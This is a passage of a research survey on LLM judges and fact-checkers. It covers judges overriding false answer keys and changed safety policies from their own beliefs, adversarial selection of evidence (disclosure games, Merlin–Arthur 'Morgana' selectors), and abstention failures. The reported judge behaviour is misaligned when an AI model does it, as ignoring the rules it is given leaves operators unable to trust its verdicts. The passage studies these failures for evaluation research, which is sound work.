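| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 → 56.7 | 98.7 → 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 → 35.1 | 84.7 → 69.1 |
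| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected most answers, whether or not they matched the reference. Given a random false reference, it correctly rejected the original answer 85.5% of the time, but accepted the answer that matched the reference only 14.0% of the time. It behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to grading from memory, accepting the original answer 77% of the time even though the reference contradicted it. GPT-5 accepted the matching answer 98.8% of the time.

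Size alone did not help. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 and 30.4 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Training a model to reason before answering seems to have helped more, though a small Qwen model with reasoning still lost 40 points on SciQ.

### Is prior belief the cause?

Lee and colleagues tested this by first asking each judge the questions. Where a judge's answer differed from the dataset's, they used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap nearly vanished. Evidently the judges could follow the grading procedure when the new reference matched their own answers.

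This result is less decisive than it looks. The test uses only questions on which the judge disagreed with the dataset, so here the original reference is the one that contradicts the judge. A strong prior belief should have lowered accuracy with the original reference and opened a gap in the other direction, but accuracy was about the same with both references. The judge's beliefs may have been weak on these questions, or the two answers may have been too similar to conflict. In one example, the dataset's word for the separation of church and state is "separationism" and GPT-4o's is "secularism".

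However, other results in the study support the same conclusion. The gap was larger when the false reference named a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it named an obscure one. It was smaller for fast-changing facts, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. Lee and colleagues also read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from cases where asking for reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o openly overrode the reference. In the Mowgli case, it noted that the reference was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and it marked the answer that matched the reference as incorrect.

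They then tried four changes to GPT-4o's instructions. The table shows the accuracy gap in points, so lower is better:

| Instructions | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples of swaps | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reason step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
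| Reason several times and take a vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Telling the judge to use only the reference narrowed the gap on all four datasets but did not close it on any of them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also reports that judges do better with explicit instructions on how to use a reference, although its references are examples of good answers rather than false ones. Step-by-step reasoning nearly removed the gap for plausible swaps on PopQA but made it much wider for absurd swaps on SciQ, where the model had more chance to notice that the reference was wrong.

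### Fact-checkers that keep their verdict without the evidence

Lee and colleagues studied only the grading of answers, and they used unrealistic answer keys, such as one that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checkers by removing evidence instead of inventing it. The checker gives a verdict and cites the sentences that support it. The researchers then delete those sentences and ask again, for up to four rounds. Once the supporting evidence is gone, the right response is "not enough information", so accuracy measured against the original label should fall to zero.

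On FEVER it often didn't:

| Checker | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share kept after one deletion | Share kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| The same Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| The same Llama, also trained on deleted evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Some of the accuracy that remains after one deletion may be legitimate, because a document can contain a second sentence that supports the claim. That is unlikely to explain why the fine-tuned Llama kept 89% of its accuracy through all four rounds. Deng and colleagues had excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning gave this model no examples where it should abstain. It was also working on FEVER, where a claim's wording reveals a lot about the correct verdict. A buyer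 who compared only accuracy would have chosen this model, because it was the most accurate of the five, even though it was among the least dependent on evidence.

The remedy was to train the model on each claim twice, once with its evidence and the usual verdict, and once without the evidence and with "not enough information" as the target. Accuracy on FEVER barely changed, but on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, it was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. At least some of that difference probably came from claims that the ordinary model had judged correctly without relying on the evidence.

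### Judges that ignore new instructions

A judge's prior beliefs can also override the rules it is told to apply. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a safety policy and asked them to label users' requests as safe or unsafe. They then changed the policy, in one version making every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. On a multilingual set of requests, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. The judges were about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they had been applying criteria learned in training all along.

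When the researchers renamed the two classes "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, the judges responded to policy changes more than twice as much. Most could also apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports are unsafe. The judges could therefore follow the instructions, and had trouble mainly where they had already learned a meaning for the words "safe" and "unsafe".

Two other studies found similar behaviour in general grading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the grading criterion for answers to medical questions without changing the answers. The verdict should have reversed every time, but did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. The judge was a small model from 2024, and some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), the rules required judges to name no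 winner when the criteria conflicted. Judges still made 577 consistent picks that the rules didn't support, all for the answer that won on more criteria, although the rules forbade that tie-break.

### What newer models do

More recent models follow supplied text more readily, at least when they answer questions. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the sentence as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The wording of the instructions mattered even more, as five models followed the sentence almost always when told to rely only on the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

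The models in that study weren't grading anything, so the figures don't show how well they would do as checkers. The figures are consistent with GPT-5's strong result with swapped references. They also suggest that a checker will be less swayed by the packet, whether the packet is right or wrong, if it is asked to work out its own answer first.

Reasoning doesn't reliably make a model rely on its documents either. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 39 models the same questions with the key fact in the text and with it missing. They ran twelve Qwen models with and without reasoning, and reasoning made ten of them more likely to answer when the fact was missing. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate rose from 28% to 57%.

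Evidence still makes a difference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied the material shown to three judges on seven benchmarks. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, yet the choice of judge mattered less than the material the judge received.

### Obey the packet or override it

A checker that obeys its packet will pass a false claim if the documents are false. A checker that overrides the packet may catch the error, but its verdict no longer measures support. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measured both sides of this trade-off in seven models. They asked each model for a verdict without evidence. If it was wrong, they supplied true evidence and counted how often the model corrected itself. If it was right, they supplied false evidence and counted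 how often it held firm:

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

A model that always obeys has a correction rate of 1 and a persistence rate of 0, so its margin is 0. A model that never changes its mind also has a margin of 0. To do better, a model has to distinguish true evidence from false, and only two of the seven had a clearly positive margin. On claims where it was confident, DeepSeek-V3 held firm against false evidence 72% of the time and accepted true corrections 41% of the time, for a margin of 0.12. For GPT-4o-mini the figures were 40% and 25%, for a margin of −0.35. False evidence misled it far more often than true evidence put it right. Larger models in the Llama 3 family did better, so current models may have improved. (How much accuracy survives when all the evidence is false is a matter for the section on false documents.)

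One argument for following the supplied documents over the checker's memory is that they can contain facts it never learned. A company's refund policy may not be in the model's training data, and public facts change. Schuster, Shah and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. A checker relying on memory from before then would still support it. Following the documents also makes a verdict auditable, because a reader can look up the passage behind it but not the model's memory.

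The case for overriding the supplied evidence is that most users want to know what is true. A checker that knows the boiling point of water on Everest should not endorse a document that gets it wrong without flagging the error. Overriding can also correct a poor reference. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a judge ignored its reference and accepted an answer that didn't match it. The question was ambiguous, and the answer was right on a more natural reading than the one the reference was based on.

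However, overriding the documents gives the most protection on well-known facts, which people seldom need to check. Jeripity Venkata found that models that had already committed to an answer kept it more often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false sentence 85% of the time on obscure subjects and 54% on popular ones. A verdict without an explanation also doesn't show whether "refuted" came from the documents or from the model's own beliefs.

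Obedience is the better choice for most products sold as grounding checks. It suits summaries, answers drawn from company documents, grading against an answer key and enforcement of a written policy, because in each case somebody has decided that the supplied text is the standard. Operators should test for obedience by deleting or altering evidence, since accuracy won't reveal it, and avoid instructions like those in *WinSyn*, which let common knowledge count as supported. Training for obedience can have side effects, though. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that fine-tuning models to reason from counterfactual text often damaged their existing knowledge.

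In public fact-checking, by contrast, the model's knowledge is a useful second source, especially when the packet comes from the open web or from someone with an interest in the verdict. But Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge that adapts readily to new information is also easier to mislead, so a fact-checker that has to keep up with the news can't simply choose the most adaptable model.

A checker can report whether the documents support a claim separately from whether the claim is true. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* labels each claim in an answer by its source and, separately, by whether it is correct. A claim can then be a correct reading of the supplied text, a misreading of it, accurate outside knowledge or an invention. A fact-checker could likewise return "supported by these documents" with a separate warning that the claim conflicts with the model's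 background knowledge, as it would for the claim that Red Bull gives you wings.

Such a warning depends on the model having prior information about the subject. It would have none to compare with the three favourable trials of a new drug, and nothing in those reports is false.

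## Selective evidence: how genuine documents produce a wrong conclusion

How much the three favourable drug trials prove depends on how the caller chose them, and the reports themselves don't reveal that. A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the drug is as likely to work as not before anyone sees a report. Each trial comes out positive with probability 0.7 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't, independently of the others. The checker knows that researchers ran ten trials, and it receives three reports, all positive. Because the two starting probabilities are equal, Bayes' rule gives

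P(drug works | packet) = a / (a + b)

Here a is the probability of receiving this packet if the drug works, and b is the probability of receiving it if the drug doesn't. Both depend on what the caller does with the ten reports.

### Three ways to choose the same reports

Suppose the caller picks three of the ten trials at random, without looking at the results. The packet is all positive only if those three trials came out positive, so a = 0.7³ = 0.343 and b = 0.2³ = 0.008.

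0.343 / (0.343 + 0.008) = 0.98

A different caller looks through the ten reports and stops after finding three positive ones, so this caller can send the packet whenever at least three of the ten are positive. If the drug works, the chance of finding fewer than three is 0.0016, so a = 0.9984. If it doesn't work, the chances of finding none, one or two are 0.1074, 0.2684 and 0.3020. These add up to 0.6778, so b = 0.3222.

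0.9984 / (0.9984 + 0.3222) = 0.76

A third caller sends every positive report there is. Three positive reports then mean that the other seven trials were not positive. There are 120 ways to choose which three of ten trials succeed, so

a = 120 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁷ = 0.0090

b = 120 × 0.2³ × 0.8⁷ = 0.2013

0.0090 / (0.0090 + 0.2013) = 0.04

The documents are identical in all three cases, but the probability that the drug works is 98%, 76% or 4%, depending on the assumed selection rule. A checker can't determine which figure is right by reading the reports more carefully. It would have to estimate P(c | E, S), where S is the rule by which the caller chose the packet, but the function V(c, E) doesn't take S as an input.

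### Why silence can count as bad news

Economists study this situation as a disclosure game. A sender holds evidence and can hide any of it but can't forge it. A receiver sees what the sender chooses to show and then acts. The sender wants the receiver's opinion to be as high as possible, whatever the truth is. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the everyday example of a salesman with a chart showing that one furnace has a lower projected lifetime cost.

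In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each used an argument known as unraveling to show that hiding evidence can be futile. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains the steps. In a simple numerical example, four sellers have products worth £10, £20, £30 and £40. Each can prove its product's value at no cost, and the buyer knows this.

1. If all four stay silent, the buyer offers the average, £25. The £40 seller does better by proving its value.
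2. Silence now means that the product is worth £10, £20 or £30, an average of £20. The £30 seller therefore proves its value too.
3. The average among the silent sellers falls to £15, so the £20 seller speaks up.
4. Only the £10 seller has nothing to gain, and the buyer can infer the value of its product from its silence.

The same reasoning applies to the ten trials. A caller with ten positive reports sends all ten, so a caller who sends nine must not have a tenth positive one. The same holds for every smaller number, so a reader can treat every missing report as negative, which is how the 4% was calculated. A caller gains nothing by withholding the seven unfavourable reports, because the reader counts them anyway.

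The argument requires three demanding conditions, which Lou (2023) lists in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*: everybody knows that the sender has the information, disclosing it costs nothing, and the receiver can verify it. The first condition usually doesn't hold for a checker. In the trial example, it required the reader to know that there were ten reports.

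### When nobody knows how much the caller holds

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when the sender may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. Suppose each of the four sellers has only a 50% chance of holding a certificate of its product's value, so a silent seller may not have one. If the £10 and £20 sellers hide their certificates and the £30 and £40 sellers show theirs, the average value of a silent seller's product is £21.67. This is more than the £10 and £20 sellers could get by disclosing, so they stay silent, while a £30 or £40 seller with a certificate still shows it. The buyer pays the right price on average, but pays £21.67 for the £10 product.

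For the drug, suppose the caller sends every positive report it has, and the only thing in doubt is the number of trials:

| Trials run | Reports withheld | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 2 | 86% |
| 6 | 3 | 69% |
| 7 | 4 | 46% |
| 8 | 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 7 | 4% |

The three reports favour the drug if the caller ran six trials or fewer, and count against it if the caller ran seven or more. A checker could assign a probability to each possible number of trials and average over them. If three trials and ten trials were equally likely, the answer would be 63%. But that figure is far too low for an honest caller who ran three trials and far too high for one who hid seven reports. It also depends on a guess about callers that nothing in the packet supports.

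A checker that doesn't know how much the caller holds therefore can't safely infer anything from the absence of further evidence. A count of the trials from someone other than the caller would help, as would proof that the record is complete, which is a matter for attestation.

A longer packet doesn't remove the doubt about what was left out. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers new hedge funds, which trade privately before they seek outside investors. Investors don't know when the private trading began, so a manager can drop the early returns and show only the later ones. Even a long published record may therefore be incomplete. Jiang also finds that some managers will disclose early poor returns they could have hidden, because a very short record makes investors assume the worst. The extra weeks of poor returns don't change the investors' opinion. A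 few unflattering documents in a packet are thus weak evidence that the caller is being candid.

### Few labels, secret tests and flexible rules

Even when the receiver knows that the sender is fully informed, unraveling can fail if the receiver has only a few possible responses. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer takes the product bundled with an add-on if the product's expected quality is at least 0.75, and the seller earns money only from that bundle. If the buyer knew the quality, the seller would sell the bundle a quarter of the time. But if every seller with quality above 0.5 proves only that its quality is at least 0.5, the average quality in this group is 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle and the seller sells it half the time. A seller with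 quality 0.9 has no reason to prove more, because the buyer already takes the bundle, which is the best response the seller can get.

Full disclosure is also a possible outcome of that game, so the theory doesn't imply that sellers will hide things. But many checkers give similarly coarse responses. If "supported" is the best label a caller can get, a caller with overwhelming evidence has no reason to send more than the minimum needed to get it, and a caller with weaker evidence can send a packet that looks the same. A score between 0 and 1 gives callers with stronger evidence a reason to send more of it, unless the product filters answers at a fixed threshold, which reduces the score to two labels again.

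Rules about the order of disclosure help less than one might expect. In Lou's model, a sender who shows a result must also show every earlier one, but can conceal later ones. Lou's example is a professor who wants a pay rise. The dean gives the research a 20% chance of being good and will grant a small rise at 40% or a big one at 80%. The professor runs a test that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. A pass raises the probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375) = 40%, which is enough for the small rise. But the professor can then secretly run a second, conclusive test and report it only if it goes well. The dean expects this, so should take a single reported pass as a sign that the second test failed. Lou shows that the professor can overcome this suspicion with a stricter first test, which bad research passes only one time in 16. A pass then raises the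 probability to 80%, enough for the big rise, so the professor has no reason to keep testing.

A sender can also avoid learning anything unwelcome. In a related model, *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) finds conditions under which the receiver learns everything the sender discovered, but the sender still influences the decision by choosing what to investigate. A company that never runs the eighth trial, or a program that searches only for favourable passages, can pass on everything it finds and still influence the decision this way.

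Asking callers to state their selection rule doesn't prevent cherry-picking if they can choose the rule after seeing the results. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in loan decisions. A lender tells a rejected applicant what would have led to acceptance, and there are often several true answers. In the paper's example, the explanation with the fewest changes would require the applicant to be male. If the lender had promised to give that explanation, giving a different one would be cherry-picking. But if the lender claims afterwards to have ranked explanations by the overall size of the change, a different one comes first, and it doesn't mention gender. Both rules are standard in the field. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect the manipulation, even with full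 access to the procedure, and they recommend fixing and standardising procedures rather than relying on detection.

For drug trials, "we send all trials with more than 500 patients" is a reasonable rule if somebody wrote it down in advance, but it offers no protection if the caller chose it after seeing which trials succeeded.

### Demanding more than a hostile caller could find

If a checker knows how many reports exist, it can require more of them than a dishonest caller could usually find to support a wrong verdict. With ten trials of a drug that doesn't work, the caller can find three positive reports 32% of the time, but five only 3.3% of the time. If the drug works, at least five trials are positive 95% of the time. The checker could therefore accept the claim that the drug works on five positive reports, reject it on six negative ones and otherwise abstain. Ten trials can't meet both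 conditions, and a caller with access to all ten reports can mislead this checker less than 5% of the time, whether or not the drug works.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a general method with three programs. Arthur is a classifier that sees only part of each input. Merlin and Morgana both see the whole input, and either may select the part Arthur sees. Merlin selects a part to help Arthur name the right class, while Morgana selects one to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of them made the selection, and it may answer "don't know".

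For two classes, −1 and 1, let c(x) be the true class of input x, and let M(x) and M′(x) be the parts that Merlin and Morgana select. Two error rates describe how well Arthur does:

completeness: P[A(M(x)) = c(x)] ≥ 1 − ε_c in each class

soundness: P[A(M′(x)) = −c(x)] ≤ ε_s in each class

Completeness is high if Arthur usually reaches the right answer with Merlin's help. Soundness is high if Morgana rarely gets Arthur to give a wrong answer. Abstaining doesn't count as a wrong answer.

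Wäldchen and colleagues designed the method so that Merlin's selection explains the classifier's decision. The method needs Morgana because a helpful selector can cheat. Suppose pictures of boats and islands all contain both sea and sky. Merlin could show only the sea for every boat and only the sky for every island. Arthur would learn this code and classify perfectly from patches that carry no information about the class. But Morgana can use the same code to mislead Arthur by showing the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to abstain when shown sea alone or sky alone, and Merlin has to find something that appears only in pictures of boats.

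An experiment with census data shows the same effect. The researchers trained the programs to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. When they didn't require soundness, Merlin showed "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, so its choice of a harmless attribute indicated the person's sex. When they required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to revealing sex directly. A larger penalty stopped that, but accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance.

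### What the Merlin–Arthur guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. To measure it, take the part that Merlin selected from one input, find all inputs that contain the same part, and count how many belong to the same class. If precision is 1, the selected part settles the class. If it is 0.5 and the classes are equally common, the part reveals nothing. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

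precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s / B), where k = κ/α

B measures how unequal the two classes are in size, and is 1 if they are equal. The number α compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's on inputs that contain a part Merlin could use to convince Arthur. The number κ, called asymmetric feature correlation, is large if a set of features is spread over many inputs in one class and packed into a few in the other.

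With classes of equal size and error rates of 10%, precision is at least 0.8 when k = 1. When k = 6, the lower bound falls to 0.5, the precision of random guessing.

Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case in which κ is 6. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other has six pictures that each show a different fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish doesn't help identify the class. But if Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur fails only on the two pictures with six objects. Completeness and soundness are both 86%, although the selected parts are worthless as evidence.

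They conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit such patterns in realistic data, but they can't confirm that a given dataset is free of them. In tests on handwritten digits, measured precision was always above the guaranteed minimum, which suggests that k was small there. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) extend the method to more complex images. They state that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and they use the theory as motivation without measuring either quantity.

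The condition on α matters most when somebody has an interest in the result. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use its own Morgana to test a company's hiring system. The test means little if the company's selector is much stronger than the auditor's.

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models that answer from retrieved text. Merlin and Morgana each hide part of a genuine passage, and the model learns to answer correctly from Merlin's version and to either answer correctly or decline when given Morgana's. In tests on three small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the training cut wrong answers on Morgana's versions by 25 to 60 percentage points compared with the original models, and left the models at least as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning did.

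This is good evidence that a model can learn to resist selective omission. However, Morgana only hides parts of a passage that the retrieval system has already supplied, and it scores each word or sentence separately instead of trying every combination. A caller who picks the documents has a much wider choice. During training, researchers also need the whole input and the right answer to see whether Morgana succeeded.

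The rule for drug trials has the same limitation. Requiring five positive reports works because there are ten trials. If a company had secretly run 40 trials of a useless drug, it could find five positive ones 92% of the time. The error rates measured on ten-trial records wouldn't apply, and the checker couldn't tell from the packet that more trials had been run.

Abstention also lets a hostile selector block a correct answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but irrelevant passages and told it to answer only from them. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly under a different instruction with no passages. Soundness in the Merlin–Arthur sense would be perfect here, even though the user would get no answers.

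Telling a model to abstain isn't enough, either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and found that they abstained far less often when the evidence was misleading than when it was missing.

### Claims that quotations can't establish

Some claims are hard to support with a few documents even when the caller is honest. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". A single quotation naming a president who was one could refute it. To support it from biographies, a checker would need the occupations of every president and a source confirming that the list is complete. Leaving out one biography could hide the only exception.

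A document might state the negative directly, as the article about the ten-per-cent brain myth did for GopherCite. The checker then depends on how thoroughly that document's author looked. In *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, a survey of 121 works, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) explain that "we identified no" means they found nothing in their collection by 31 August 2026, not that nothing exists. They add that their own late additions show how quickly such statements go out of date.

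A negative claim that names the collection, the search and the date is easier to support, because a record of the search can establish it, but it's weaker than the claim most readers want. Menick and colleagues suggest treating a negative claim as supported if an opponent with a reason to find an exception fails to find one, which could narrow the gap between the two claims.

They consider statistical claims harder still. Their example is "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". Probably no article says this, so the caller has nothing to quote. The caller could send ten plant articles without the word, but their value as evidence depends on how the caller picked them. If 30% or more of plant articles contained "foam", ten articles drawn at random would all lack it at most about 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so a random sample would be strong evidence for the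 claim. The same ten articles would be almost no evidence if the caller had searched for articles without the word.

This is the same problem as in the three drug trials. Claims that something is typical, common or increasing are also statistical, though they often don't include a number. A quotation can illustrate such a claim, but supporting it requires a full count, a sample drawn by a known method, or a source based on one of these.

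### True claims that mislead

A claim can also follow from complete and accurate evidence and still leave readers with a false belief. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, look at fact-checkers that translate claims into formal logic and test whether they follow from verified statements. Suppose the only verified statement is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. These two claims then follow from it:

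- "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." Readers will take this to mean that other countries might face the increase.
- "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." Readers will take this to mean that a cut in interest rates would prevent the increase.

The verified statement supports neither inference. Ordinary readers assume that a speaker mentions an alternative or a condition because it matters, but in standard logic a sentence follows from the premises whenever it cannot be false while they are true. Human raters applying Rashkin and colleagues' attribution standard could reject both claims because their instructions cover misleading wording, while a purely logical checker would pass them.

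Removing context from a claim can cause the opposite error. If somebody shortens a statement that John Smith supports one kind of regulation to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation in healthcare and return "refuted". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a practical test: missing context matters only if including it would change the verdict. The same test separates selective evidence from harmless omission, but a checker can apply it only with access to what was left out.

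Chan and colleagues suggest asking a language model which further conclusions readers are likely to draw from a claim, checking each one against the evidence, and lowering the claim's score for every conclusion that fails. They argue from constructed examples and don't test the method, and they acknowledge that the model may invent inferences no reader would make. A checker also can't reject every claim that isn't logically valid, because many reasonable inferences aren't. For example, when people hear that the Federal Reserve might raise interest rates, most reasonably conclude that it might not.

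The method would help with the narrow but true claim that three trials found a benefit. A likely further conclusion is that most trials of the drug were positive. A checker with information on all ten trials would reject that conclusion and mark the claim down. A checker given only the three favourable reports could easily accept the conclusion, because every trial in those reports was positive.

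## Whether checkers notice that evidence is missing or mixed

A checker may return neither "supported" nor "refuted" because the packet lacks something needed to settle the claim, or because it contains evidence on both sides. One claim in AVeriTeC, made in November 2020, is that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The evidence shows that emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472.3 million in 2017, but that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The annotators labelled this evidence conflicting.

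If the packet contained only the 2007 figure, the evidence would be insufficient, and a search for later figures could fix that. With all three parts present, the checker already has both sides. Another search might find a reason to prefer one of them, such as a later correction, but it can't fix a checker that reads both sides and reports only one.

### Deleting part of the evidence

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether checkers notice missing evidence. They trained three small language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on each of three datasets: FEVER, VitaminC, and HoVer, whose claims need two to four Wikipedia sentences to verify. They then took claims that all three models had judged correctly and deleted part of the evidence, either a whole sentence or a grammatically optional part of one, such as a date, a number, an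 adverb or a subordinate clause. Human annotators decided whether the remaining text still settled the claim.

In 1,000 cases, all three models treated the shortened evidence as sufficient, and the annotators disagreed in 430 of them. In another 1,000 cases, all three models reported that something was missing, and the annotators agreed in 972. A unanimous warning was therefore much more reliable than a unanimous lack of one. (The 43% isn't a general miss rate, because the researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of each outcome.)

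When the models judged the evidence sufficient, annotators disagreed more often if a sentence had been deleted (275 of 400 cases) than if a phrase had been (155 of 600). The models detected a missing date 63% of the time but a missing adverb only 21%. In one example, the claim states that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*, but with "heavily" deleted, the source establishes only that he revised it.

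Training on shortened evidence raised the models' scores on this task by up to 17.8 points and their ordinary fact-checking scores by up to 2.6. Deng and colleagues later used much the same remedy for the fine-tuned Llama model, training it on claims with their evidence removed.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text retrieved for a question-answering system as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille would make the text sufficient.

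A system can apply the definition while running, because nobody has to know the right answer. The definition also doesn't require the text to be true. A document falsely stating that water boils at 100°C at every altitude is sufficient for a question about the boiling point at the summit of Everest.

Contradictory text can count as insufficient under this definition, so the label doesn't separate mixed evidence from missing evidence, as a checker needs to. A system that searches again whenever the supplied documents are "insufficient" may search for evidence it already has.

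Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A simpler method, which checked only whether the known correct answer appeared in the text, agreed on 81%.

Joren and colleagues used the Gemini rater to study how models behaved with and without sufficient text. The larger models usually answered well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Retrieved text also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is expected, because retrieval makes more questions answerable, but wrong answers also became more common than abstentions.

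Models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text correctly, partly from memory and partly by guessing, so abstaining on all of them would have lost those correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised the share of its given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. A grounding checker loses less by abstaining, because an answer from memory doesn't show that the documents support it.

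### Abstention in newer models

The models in those two studies are old, but the problem persists. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that 35 of their 39 models answered when the key fact was missing more often than they abstained when it was present. Llama-3.3-70B answered 33% of questions whose key fact was missing and declined 8% of those whose text was complete. For the newer Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 23% and 7%. Olmo-3-7B had the opposite problem, answering only 12% of the questions with a missing fact but declining 48% of those with complete text.

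The strictest measure requires a model to answer a question correctly when given the relevant fact and to abstain when not. The best result was 64%, for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning. All the models tested were open-weight and were answering questions, so the figures don't apply directly to the leading commercial models or to claim checking.

A model can learn to abstain without learning to notice missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions that combine several facts and to abstain on single-fact questions. The text was always complete for the first type and always had a gap for the second. Afterwards the model answered 63% of the several-fact questions that had a gap and declined 62% of the single-fact questions that had none. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question. Training on each question both with and without a gap in its text reduced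 these errors to 18% and 8%.

A verdict of "not enough information" doesn't prove that evidence is missing. In the small collections of Pavlíček and colleagues, the simple system wrongly gave that verdict to 34 supported or refuted claims, and the supplied evidence was complete for 33 of them.

### Two rare labels in the AVeriTeC competitions

Two public competitions show how complete fact-checking systems handle these cases. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, report on 21 entries, and Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, on seven. A system earned credit for a claim only if its verdict was right and its evidence was close enough to the annotators'. The scores by correct label were:

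| | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
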